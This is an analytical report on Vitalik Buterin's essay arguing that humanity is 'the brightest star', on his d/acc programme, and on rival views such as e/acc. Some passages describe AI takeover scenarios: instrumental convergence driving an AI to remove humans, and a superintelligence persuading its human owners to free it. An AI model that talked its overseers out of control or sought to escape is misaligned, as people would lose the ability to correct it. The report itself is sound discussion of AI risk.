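# Vitalik Buterin's claim that humanity is "the brightest star"

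## What Buterin's essay claims about humanity

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions and programs that many independent computers maintain with no company in charge. He created it at 19, and by late 2023 it was the second most valuable blockchain in the world (Roberts, 2023, *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*). On 27 November 2023 he posted *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), an essay of about 10,000 words, on his website. Most of it discusses which technologies people should speed up and which they should handle with care. In the last section, "We are the brightest star", which is only about 500 words long, he claims that humans are the most valuable thing anyone has found in the universe, because they alone sometimes try to be good.

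### What the essay answered

Buterin opens with two events of that autumn. The first was the publication of a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only limitless source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to get technology. Andreessen says markets and technology combine to form the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, which spirals upward forever. The manifesto reads like a creed, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 113 uses of "We believe" in about 5,200 words. Andreessen opposes any slowing of AI, arguing that it will cause deaths AI would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. His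 list of hostile ideas includes "existential risk" (the danger that something kills off humanity or ruins its future for good), sustainability, de-growth and depopulation.

Andreessen says he believes in humanity, and he wants 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. But his case doesn't depend on people being good. He writes that one merit of markets is that they "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned", which he thinks is lucky, given what people are like. He admires people for their ambition and mastery, and he values a large population because more people will have more ideas. Buterin agrees with much of this but gives a quite different reason for caring about humanity.

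The second event was the fight over who should run OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later the company agreed to take him back. Buterin saw the same debate played out in these events, because much of the discussion concerned superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task) and whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

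People argued about that, but it doesn't seem to have been why the board acted. According to the summary OpenAI published of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Sworn testimony from 2026 is consistent with that finding. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the former director Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. This doesn't undermine Buterin's essay, which addresses the public argument and offers no theory of the board's motives.

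Buterin calls his own attitude to technology "warm, but nuanced". He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the gains from food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh the dips from the two world wars. He thinks delaying such progress by even ten years would do terrible harm. He disagrees with Andreessen about the need to steer technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became good because people who feared climate change spent decades working on them and paying for them. Buterin credits these successes to deliberate, coordinated effort and explicitly denies that a "techno-capital machine" produced them. Three captioned drawings near the start illustrate the same point. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead, and Buterin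 sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some of them bad.

Buterin thinks choosing the path matters most with AI. People have panicked about many inventions, including the printing press and the telephone, and he thinks the pessimists turned out wrong on balance every time. He doesn't think that record settles much about AI, because AI is a new type of mind with a serious chance of overtaking human faculties and becoming the "new apex species on the planet". The precedents he offers are humans overtaking monkeys and the origin of life. Andreessen had written that humans are the apex predator, but Buterin isn't sure they will keep that position. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, remarked that the essay's stance is not solely "slow down" or "go faster". The practical programme Buterin draws from this stance, called d/acc, favours technologies of defence over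 those of attack.

### The closing argument

Buterin begins the last section by saying that he loves technology because it expands human potential. Ten thousand years ago, people could make hand tools, build basic houses and change which plants grew on a small patch of land. Now they can build towers 800 metres tall and hold all recorded knowledge in one hand. They live twice as long and no longer expect their friends to die suddenly of disease. These are all things people can now do or no longer have to fear, so on this account technology gets its value from how it improves people's lives.

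If Buterin wants to say that technology is good because it extends human power, he needs a reason to think that extending human power is good. Giving better tools to a species that was mostly a menace would be bad, and sending it to other planets would be worse. Buterin recognizes this and gives his reason immediately. He says that the achievements are "deeply good", and that spreading to the planets and stars would be too, "because I believe humanity is deeply good".

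Buterin addresses the rest of the passage to people who think the opposite. He mentions the voluntary human extinction movement, whose members think the Earth would be better off without humans, and a larger number of people who would like there to be far fewer. Both groups think humanity is bad for the planet. He lists the charges that humans cheat, steal, colonise, make war, and mistreat other species or wipe them out. He doesn't mention anyone here who would like AI to take humanity's place.

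He denies none of it. His answer is a question: "compared to what?"

It is fair to ask what humanity is being compared with, because anyone who says the Earth would be better off without humans is already comparing two worlds, one with people and one with only animals, plants, rock and sunlight. Comparing humanity with an imaginary species of saints doesn't show which world is better, since neither world contains saints. If the claim is that humans make things worse, they should be compared with what would remain without them.

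Buterin begins the comparison with humans themselves, who he says are often mean but much more often kind, and who work together for their common benefit. Even in war, he says, they often take some care to protect civilians, though not nearly enough, and far more than people took two thousand years ago. He expects that meat that involves no animals may become widely available over the next century, which would end what he regards as the largest moral catastrophe humans can justly be blamed for today. Buterin therefore agrees with humanity's critics about the worst item on their list, but defends humans on the grounds that they can recognise such a catastrophe and set about stopping it.

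Buterin next compares humans with cats. He writes that there is no situation in which a cat will adopt a whole way of life that excludes eating mice "as a matter of ethical principle". Cats leave mice alone when they are full, sleepy or unable to catch them, but never out of concern for the mouse. Some humans do give up meat out of concern for the animals, and the comparison doesn't require most humans to do so.

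Buterin's last example is the Sun, which grows a little brighter every year and in about a billion years will have made the Earth too hot for life. Does the Sun, he asks, "even think about the genocide that it is going to cause"? The joke implies a serious argument, which he leaves the reader to work out. Judged only by harm to living species, the Sun will one day do worse than humanity ever has, since it will leave nothing alive. Yet nobody thinks the Sun is wicked, because blame makes sense only for a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Cats and stars are not moral agents, so they can earn neither blame nor credit. Critics who blame humans for causing extinctions are therefore already treating humans as beings that could have seen the wrong and stopped.

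Buterin concludes from these comparisons that, of everything people have known and seen in the universe, "we, humans, are the brightest star". His reason is that humans are the only known thing that will sometimes "make an earnest effort to care about 'the good'" and adjust its behaviour to serve the good better. This report calls that the moral-effort criterion. To meet it, a being must sincerely try to care about what is good, and the attempt must affect what it does. A person who wept over the slaughterhouse but never changed their behaviour would meet only the first requirement. The ozone layer, which the essay discusses much earlier, is a good example of meeting both. People saw that they were doing damage, cared, and signed a treaty that changed what they did.

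Buterin also writes that if the Earth, or any other part of the universe, still has the beauty of Earthly life in two billion years, human work will be the reason, through such means as space travel and geoengineering (the deliberate, large-scale alteration of a planet's climate or surroundings). The Sun will have made the Earth too hot for life a billion years before then, so Earthly life will survive that long only if somebody moves it or shades it. Buterin doesn't predict that anybody will.

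### Three claims folded together

The passage makes three claims about humanity, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. Because the passage is brief, they are easy to read as a single claim that humans are wonderful.

Buterin compares humans with everything else anyone has observed so far and claims that only humans ever try to be good. He hedges this factual claim three times in one sentence. He says humans are the one thing "that we know about" that does this, so he makes no claim about beings nobody has met. He also admits that the effort often fails ("even if imperfectly") and that much of the time humans make no effort at all ("sometimes"). Because he already grants these failings, a longer list of human crimes wouldn't refute him. A critic would have to find something else that tries to be good, or show that what looks like moral effort in humans never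 is.

Buterin's conclusion also depends on the premise that things in the universe deserve to be ranked by their effort to be good. Uniqueness alone wouldn't support the conclusion, since only humans cook and nobody concludes from this that they are the brightest star. Buterin never states the premise separately, but implies it with the word "brightest". He doesn't include intelligence, happiness, power or belonging to the human species in the criterion. Humans come first because they meet it, and its wording would be the same if something else had met it.

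The third claim is that humans can protect other life, and it doesn't depend on the moral-effort criterion. Someone who dismisses that criterion as sentimental and cares only about whales and forests could still have a reason to want humans around, because nothing else on Earth shows any sign of being able to keep whales and forests alive after the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Put as strongly as the text allows, the argument runs like this:

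1. Anyone who says that the Earth would be better off without humans is ranking humans below the things that would remain.
2. None of those things, so far as anyone knows, ever tries to do good. They help or harm without considering the matter.
3. Humans do sometimes try, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.
4. Trying to be good, and changing because of it, is what makes a thing most valuable.
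5. So humans are the most valuable thing known.
6. Even for someone who rejects step 4 and values only the rest of nature, humans are its one known chance of outlasting the Sun's warming.

Buterin gives two reasons in the passage for thinking well of humanity. The first is that people are kind more often than they are mean, which is a claim about the overall balance of human conduct. The second is that they sometimes try to be good, which is a claim about what kind of beings they are. The thesis rests on the second reason, the only one that appears in those steps. If historians showed that cruelty had outweighed kindness over the whole human past, it would be harder to call humanity "deeply good", but the comparison with the cat and the Sun would still hold.

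After praising humanity, Buterin says that people need to build and accelerate, but he also asks what they are accelerating towards. He thinks this century may settle humanity's fate for millennia, and that it could end in one of several inescapable traps or in a future where humans "retain our freedom and agency". With AI, the trap that concerns him most is one where humans survive comfortably as pets. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) returns to the question and discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that give people safety and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

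## From the value of humanity to a plan for AI

Most people would rather not die, so they already have a reason to want humans to survive superintelligence. The claim that humanity is the brightest star adds something only when survival isn't in question. Suppose the machines are friendly, everyone is healthy and well fed, and nothing people decide makes any difference to what happens. Buterin thinks this would be a bad future, and he argues at length in the 2023 essay that friendly superintelligence leads to it. He doesn't explain in that argument why comfort isn't enough, but the closing section offers a reason. If humans are valuable because they sometimes try to be good and change what they do, then it matters whether their actions still make any difference.

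Buterin never draws this connection explicitly, and it is fairly loose. People who had lost control of the future could still be kind to their neighbours and refuse to eat animals. They would lose larger moral efforts, such as the one that produced the ozone treaty, because AI would settle those matters. So the thesis gives a reason for humans to keep some say over large decisions, but it doesn't show how much.

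### Why friendly AI might leave humans as pets

Buterin takes extinction seriously. He relies on an argument called instrumental convergence, according to which AIs with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. Whatever a superintelligent AI wanted, it could probably get more of it by acquiring resources and keeping itself safe. The Earth has resources and humans might threaten the AI, so it could have reasons to get rid of humans without hating them. He calls this argument speculative, but thinks it deserves some worry because it has survived over a decade of scrutiny.

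Buterin then considers what happens if things go well. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, from fiction or anywhere else. The most common answer by far was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in a series of novels by Iain Banks. Humans there live on good terms with enormously intelligent AIs called Minds. Medicine could keep people alive indefinitely, though most choose about 400 years. But the Minds run everything. Buterin points out that when a human seems to be the hero of one of the books, that person is usually acting for a Mind. One of the few exceptions, Zakalwe, has a role because he can do immoral things the Minds don't want to do. A climber who wants real danger has to tell the Mind not to catch them. Buterin concludes that in a world dominated by friendly superintelligence it is very hard for humans to be "anything other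 than pets".

The Culture is more useful as a test of what people want than as a forecast, since novels can't show what AI will do. It works as a test because it was the most popular answer Buterin got, and even there the humans have almost nothing important to do. Calling those humans "pets" doesn't refute someone who would happily give AI control and live on under it.

Buterin thinks the obvious alternative, superintelligent AI that obeys humans, would be very unstable. In *Star Trek*, human crews give orders to their ships' computers. He thinks this stage would last perhaps ten years before the computers ran the ships and dropped features meant for humans, such as large hallways and artificial gravity. A human giving orders would be less intelligent than the machine and know less, so civilisations that let the machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines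 might also persuade humans to free them. He asks whether a reader who was the legal slave of an eight-year-old could, given enough time to talk, persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He hasn't run the experiment, but his instinct is a strong yes.

The competition argument is better than the one about the enslaved adult. The adult tries to persuade the child because they want to be free. An AI that wanted to obey would have no such motive, and whether people can build one is the point in dispute. The competition argument applies even if no AI rebels. If an army that lets its AI decide beats an army that waits for human approval, people will give up control themselves through a series of sensible decisions. But this pressure exists only when there are rivals, so anyone who wants machines to stay obedient has a reason to want a single authority with no competitors.

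### One AI project or many

Some people who worry about AI want roughly that. Their proposals included a multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI, and a "pivotal act", in which an AI would rearrange the world once so that humans stayed in charge. Buterin thinks that a successful consortium would naturally become a minimal world government. His main practical objection is that people don't trust anybody to run it.

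His evidence is nine small polls that he ran online in November 2023. He asked whether people would prefer one group to get highly advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or everyone to wait ten years. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, and he ran each version on three platforms. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

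The polls are weak evidence about the public. The respondents were presumably mostly people who follow a cryptocurrency founder, who tend to distrust central authority, so the nine polls aren't nine independent findings. Early in the essay, Buterin worries that the votes for delay show people underrate technology, because a decade's delay does so much harm. Later he treats the same votes as a warning to anyone who wants to restrict AI to a few developers. Both points could be right, but people who underrate the harm of delay are poor judges of whether delay is better. The polls support only the narrower claim that a single project would struggle to win consent, at least from people like these.

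Buterin has stronger grounds for his own distrust. According to a Chinese proverb, the sky is high and the emperor is far away, meaning that even despots have limited attention and must rely on subordinates who may disobey. AI could remove that limit. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that AI would similarly let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to start a war or fire on a crowd, but robots wouldn't refuse. With enough surveillance, such a regime might last forever. Most humans would then lose their agency to other humans, even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

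The opposite approach is to have many companies and people build many AIs, so that none becomes much stronger than the rest. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI", and he has seen the same problem in Ethereum, whose developers and users try to stop any one program from running more than half of the network. The most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because of people's deliberate efforts, not market forces. He expects the balance to be harder to keep with AI, since an AI that can improve itself may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than humans, nobody will be able to restore it.

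In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained how a small lead could become a large one. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic breakthrough, because whoever found it could use it to find all the other improvements first.

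A simple model shows how much a developer's lead depends on the way AI capability grows. Let *x* be an AI's capability, and suppose it grows at a fixed percentage rate, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. A developer who starts 10% ahead of a rival stays 10% ahead. Now suppose the percentage rate rises in proportion to capability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². With the same head start, the leader is 22% ahead by the time the rival has doubled its capability. When the rival has grown fivefold, the lead is 83%, and when it has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable. The model doesn't show which kind of growth AI will have, and it leaves out copying, theft and researchers who change jobs, all of which help rivals catch up.

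Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that frontier AI isn't a natural monopoly and that concentrated power is the greatest risk. If he is right, polytheism is more stable than Buterin feared. Buterin's other complaint would remain, because superintelligent AIs in a stable balance could still keep humans as pets.

### Merging with AI

Buterin prefers that humans merge with AI, which he calls a "happy path", though he puts a question mark after it. This route begins with ordinary software. The leading AI image generators of 2023 made a picture from a single instruction. Buterin would rather have tools like the AI features in Photoshop, where an artist and an AI improve a draft together. He also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI into parts for planning, acting and interpreting information, with people giving feedback between the parts.

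He doesn't think hand-operated tools will be enough. Someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government can stop every small group with a few graphics chips. His next step is therefore brain-computer interfaces, which could cut the time for an exchange between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. The steps after that are biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer. An uploaded person could keep backups to protect themselves from physical harm.

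Buterin likes this route because it keeps humans involved in the decisions. Human feedback at every step reduces the incentive to leave high-level planning to the AI, and the chance that the AI does something contrary to human values. He also thinks developers would accept merging more readily than a pause, because it would give them something to build. AI safety campaigners mostly tell developers to stop, while e/acc, the online movement for the fastest possible progress, tells them they are already heroes.

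He admits that the risks are considerable. These devices would read from and write to people's brains, some of the steps are irreversible, and powerful people might get the benefits first. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of companies with proprietary products. He also argues that all these problems would be worse with AIs that act independently of humans.

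Merging may not escape his own objection to *Star Trek*, though. A brain-computer interface shortens the delay between brain and machine, but it doesn't make the brain a thousand times faster. If civilisations where humans play a secondary role outperform the others, an AI working alone should outperform a person with an implant, because the person is the slow part. Uploading might remove that limit, though people disagree about whether an uploaded person would still be human. Uploading would also have to arrive in time. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, observes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and nothing comparable has happened with uploading.

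The early steps are worth taking even if they don't win that race. In his March 2026 talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) argued that AI should be a "bicycle for the mind" that makes a person's own effort go further. He contrasted this with a vision he associates with big AI companies, in which enormous, identical data centres automate everything as fast as possible.

### The programme of defence

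d/acc is a broader programme, and most of it has nothing to do with merging. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that work without a powerful central authority. Buterin thinks geography shows why this matters. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, and he believes such places find it easier to stay free, while the open Eurasian steppes were the "exact opposite of a governance utopia". Technology might give everyone some of the advantages of mountains.

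He divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each again. Large-scale physical defence includes resilient infrastructure, such as the Starlink satellites that helped keep Ukraine online during the war. Small-scale physical defence is mostly biology. He would like people to be able to detect a new disease and have vaccines ready worldwide within a month, perhaps as nasal sprays they could take at home.

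Buterin divides defence in the world of bits into cyber defence and info defence, according to how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks such as hacking, where they usually can agree. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. Info defence deals with misinformation, where people often can't agree on the attacker. His example is Community Notes, a Twitter system that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

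Buterin acknowledges that d/acc rests on an older principle. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, call it differential technology development. It means trying to have protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Researchers at Oxford set it out in 2022.

Buterin intends d/acc to apply even if worries about AI turn out to be largely unfounded, so it doesn't depend on his thesis about humanity. Anyone who thinks human lives and freedom matter, as almost everyone does, has reason to want better vaccines and safer computers, even if they don't believe humans are the most valuable thing in the known universe. After describing the four fields, Buterin concedes that he hasn't yet dealt with superintelligence. The thesis matters mainly for what he says next, about who controls superintelligent AI and whether humans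 keep any agency.

Critics have doubted that defence can protect people from AI as Buterin hopes. The successes he cites, such as the recovery of the ozone layer and the clearing of London's smog, came after people had lived with the damage for years. He concludes that one version of technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, but that works only if people survive the first version. If a superintelligent AI got out of control, there might be no second try, and AI might help attackers more than defenders even before then. Buterin agrees that extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage, and his programme for pandemics puts protection in place beforehand. But air filters and vaccines protect against particular threats, and in his 2023 essay he names no equivalent defence against an AI that can invent new threats.

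Buterin's plan also leaves open who pays. He writes that maximising profit won't automatically lead people to the right technologies, yet under d/acc he wants developers to build profitable things. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin doesn't specify the necessary changes to markets. This is a real gap, because clean indoor air, for example, protects people who never paid for the filter, so a company that sells filters can't charge for all the good it does. Buterin's own work in the field has relied on charity. Balvi, which funds research on Covid and other airborne diseases, got its money from a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency.

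### A pause button

A little over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) returned to the programme and to his fear that AI built the wrong way could bring doom or permanent human disempowerment. According to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*, he admitted that the first essay had made only "vague appeals" against building risky forms of superintelligence. He now offered two measures, and he partly addressed Nielsen's question by discussing how to fund public goods.

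The milder measure was legal liability. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, it would fall on AI's users, the intermediaries who deploy it and its developers. This would give each group a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to approve every model. But liability works badly for the risk of human extinction, because no court could collect damages afterwards.

For those cases he proposed a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computer hardware, which he would support only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years to give humanity time to prepare. Coinlive reported that one critic called this naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful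 AI is difficult.

That reply is fair but doesn't answer the point about enforcement. The proposal at least fits his polls better than a single AI project does, because pausing everyone's hardware would delay AI without giving anyone a monopoly. But somebody would still have to control the button, and a government that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

### The dispute with Scott Alexander

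By late 2026 the argument had moved to what people should do if no pause comes. Scott Alexander, an essayist whom Buterin has counted among his heroes since his teens, had criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters hold that companies worried about AI safety must stop building dangerous AI, and their worried employees must quit, even if competitors carry on. They ask the same of countries. Alexander prefers a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen and wants to keep a fallback, "Plan C".

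In Plan C, as Buterin describes it, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and work on making one AI safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. He objects that this is much the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both, people who think they are the good guys conclude that they should get dangerous AI first.

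He supports this with Alexander's own earlier argument that people should prefer "asymmetric weapons", which work better for those who are right. Logical debate is one, because good evidence is easier to find for true claims, but violence works just as well for bad people as for good ones. Buterin thinks racing for superintelligence is like violence in this respect, since every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that if several companies followed Plan C, he expects each to treat the others' progress as a threat, which would produce the race they all said they wanted to avoid.

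Alexander replied that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and an agreement among the careful companies second. He rejects surrender after bargaining fails. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares SURA to asking Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace responds by imagining that drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and that a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

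In Pace's comparison, unlike the one with Ukraine, the better side's own project endangers everyone. A safety-minded company's superintelligence might also kill everyone if it goes wrong, so Pace's comparison is closer on that point. But it assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander worries that nobody will stop the race. If the race would go just as fast without a careful company, and worse people would lead it, Alexander has a good case for staying. That case is much weaker if the company's progress also speeds up its rivals. Mowshowitz accepts that many of the futures in which humanity survives may involve Plan C. He expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out would probably help even in those futures.

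Buterin also objects that even if Plan C produces a safe AI, a small group would have decided the future for everyone else. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his concern that people outside the company's home country would have no legally binding claim to the gains. His alternative includes widely distributed defensive tools, international oversight, and AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all.

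Buterin has more faith here in spreading AI widely than he did in 2023, when he thought a balance among many AIs would be unstable. Open weights would help people who are a little behind defend themselves, but they would also help attackers. If AI's growth turns out to be faster than exponential, last year's weights won't give much protection against whoever has this year's.

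## Opposing views of humanity's future

Buterin's plan for AI assumes that people should still exist and make the important decisions after superintelligence arrives. Many people disagree with at least part of this. The voluntary human extinction movement, which he names in his closing passage, wants humans to die out so that other species can recover. The founders of e/acc want civilisation to grow as fast as possible and don't mind whether its members are biological. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace people. In late 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about handover, in which humans survive but AI decides where humanity goes.

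### Letting humanity die out

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and its supporters believe that if humans phase themselves out, the Earth's biosphere will return to good health.

The argument is based on the harm humans do to other species. People have driven many species to extinction, and they farm and build on land where wild animals would otherwise live. If people stopped having children, this harm would lessen as the population fell, and nobody would have to die early. The movement relies on persuasion, so its plan works only if people are willing to give up having children, partly for the sake of other species.

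Knight (1991), in *These EXIT Times*, the movement's newsletter, described how this might happen. The first sign of success would be that the population's growth rate stopped rising, perhaps as early as the start of the 21st century. Later the population would stop growing and begin to shrink. As more people chose to have no children, surviving wildlife would repopulate the land and wilderness would expand. Knight thought this would be "a better life for all", including the remaining humans, because human life would become more valuable as it became rarer.

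Most of these benefits would arrive long before the last human died. People who want a much smaller population, but not extinction, could therefore accept most of Knight's reasoning. Buterin is replying to them as well.

### The physics behind e/acc

Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and then founded Extropic, which develops energy-efficient AI hardware. He promoted e/acc online anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his identity in late 2023. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he tells people trying to build an artificial god that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

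This god is a tendency in physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin with the origin of life. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter can rearrange itself to draw energy from its surroundings in ways that help it persist and copy itself. Living things capture free energy (energy that can still do work, such as that in sunlight or food), use it, and leave it spread out in a less useful form, which raises entropy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at this.

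They treat everything that came later as the same process. Evolution favours things that copy themselves well, because more copies use up more free energy. Intelligence has the same effect on a shorter timescale, since an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its genes to change. They suggest consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough.

Jezos and bayeslord call companies and states "meta-organisms" because each is made of many individuals. These compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to go to those most useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea they connect with Nick Land.

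Their case against central control depends on variety. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness:

d*w̄*/d*t* ∝ Var(*w*)

Here *w* is an individual's fitness and *w̄* is the average. For example, suppose every company in one economy grows by 5% a year, while in another economy half the companies grow by 10% and half don't grow at all. Average growth starts at 5% in both. After ten years the first economy is 63% larger and the second is 80% larger, because the fast-growing companies have become a bigger share of the total. By then the second economy's growth rate has risen to about 7%.

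Jezos and bayeslord think regulators reduce this variety to make society easier to control. They add that regulators have incomplete information and rely on models simple enough for humans to understand, while the economy is too chaotic to predict. If the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system suffers. Jezos and bayeslord would therefore let people discover a new technology's uses through the free market.

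After mostly describing how they think the world works, they say people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation become larger and smarter and capture more energy. They describe e/acc as having faith in this process of adaptation and trying to speed it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and e/acc holds that intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to reach it. The movement therefore has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning it doesn't matter to e/acc whether a mind runs on living cells or on something else. Some supporters, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They contrast this with transhumanism, which seeks to improve humans through technology, and say that treating transhumanism as the only moral path will one day look like the belief that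 the Sun goes round the Earth.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also answers two worries about this. The first is that unconscious machines might replace humans, leaving nobody to enjoy the future. The paper argues that unconscious intelligences would lose out in competition with conscious ones. The second is simply the fear of being overtaken. The paper argues that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had been afraid of the new species that branched off from it.

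### What e/acc's supporters want

People can support e/acc without accepting any of this physics. Many just want new medicines, cheap energy and better software to arrive sooner, for the benefit of people. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that Verdon has called e/acc a framework that others can "fork", or copy and modify as programmers do with software, and it counts d/acc as one such fork. The post accepts that minds will eventually need new substrates, but it also favors humans themselves expanding into the solar system this century.

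Verdon's position has become more moderate in some ways. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he said that he had once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is needed. He thinks that because so little information reaches the top of a society, those at the top should give only a few broad instructions, as the US Federal Reserve does when it makes a single choice for the whole economy. He might accept some regulation of AI on this model, but for now he prefers none. He also said that he had invented Beff Jezos as a deliberately extreme character to counterbalance the people in the San Francisco Bay Area who feared AI.

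Verdon still holds the central doctrine, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". In his view, anything that stays the same while its surroundings change will eventually die out, including humanity. Humans could evolve quickly, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines, and some minds will have no connection to humans at all. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it, since he thinks nobody can stop it.

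To show how acceleration can protect people, he imagines two copies of the Earth, one that keeps advancing and one that shuts progress down under a world government. When an asteroid approaches, the first has the technology to protect itself, but the asteroid wipes out the second. So he thinks people who want humanity to last should want faster progress, even if humans change a great deal along the way.

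Verdon measures progress by how much energy a civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. He rejects the view that morality is about increasing pleasure and reducing suffering. He says pain is a rough signal that something threatens an organism's survival, so it would be better to aim directly at persistence, which he thinks physicists can measure. People who aim at pleasure may end up with slot machines and drugs.

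None of this commits him to getting rid of people. He told Manifold that he wants "a symbiotic outcome", in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. AI might help humans live longer and become more intelligent, and he thinks biology still has a lot of unused potential, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Manifold's host, the physicist Stephen Hsu, was more blunt about control, saying that something has gone very badly wrong if "some ape-like thing" that can hold only ten objects in mind is still running things in the far future.

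Verdon's greatest fear is that one company or country will get much stronger AI than everyone else and use it to dominate them. He wants AI to be open source and people to own computers and personal AIs that they control. He proposes a right to AI computing power equivalent to Americans' Second Amendment right to bear arms. He said he would rather die than live under a world government that used a single AI to manufacture public consent.

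### How Buterin answers e/acc

In his 2023 essay, Buterin shares much of the attitude of e/acc, which he describes as appreciating the enormous benefits of technology and wanting them sooner. He thinks the FDA, which approves drugs in the United States, is far too willing to delay or block them. He complains that 20 deaths in a medical experiment cause more outcry than 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment. He mentions the slow approval of Covid tests and vaccines, and of malaria vaccines.

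But Buterin thinks people can take this attitude too far. Besides worrying about AI, he is uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology. In 2023 Ukraine was defending itself with American-made weapons, so it was easy to see them as a force for good. Being enthusiastic about such weapons in general requires believing that the most technologically powerful country will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. He asks whether an e/acc supporter has to be an "America maximalist", betting on both the country's success and its government's morals.

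Buterin also disagrees with Jezos and bayeslord about what makes technology turn out well. They trust competition to find the best uses for it, while he rejects the idea of an automatic "techno-capital machine" and wants people to direct technology's development.

Even so, he invites e/acc supporters to join him, telling them near the end of the essay that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective and intentional. He makes similar offers to seven other groups, among them libertarians, public health advocates and effective altruists, so this isn't a special concession. He is addressing people who want faster technology, and he doesn't discuss the thermodynamic argument or the claim that it doesn't matter whether minds are biological.

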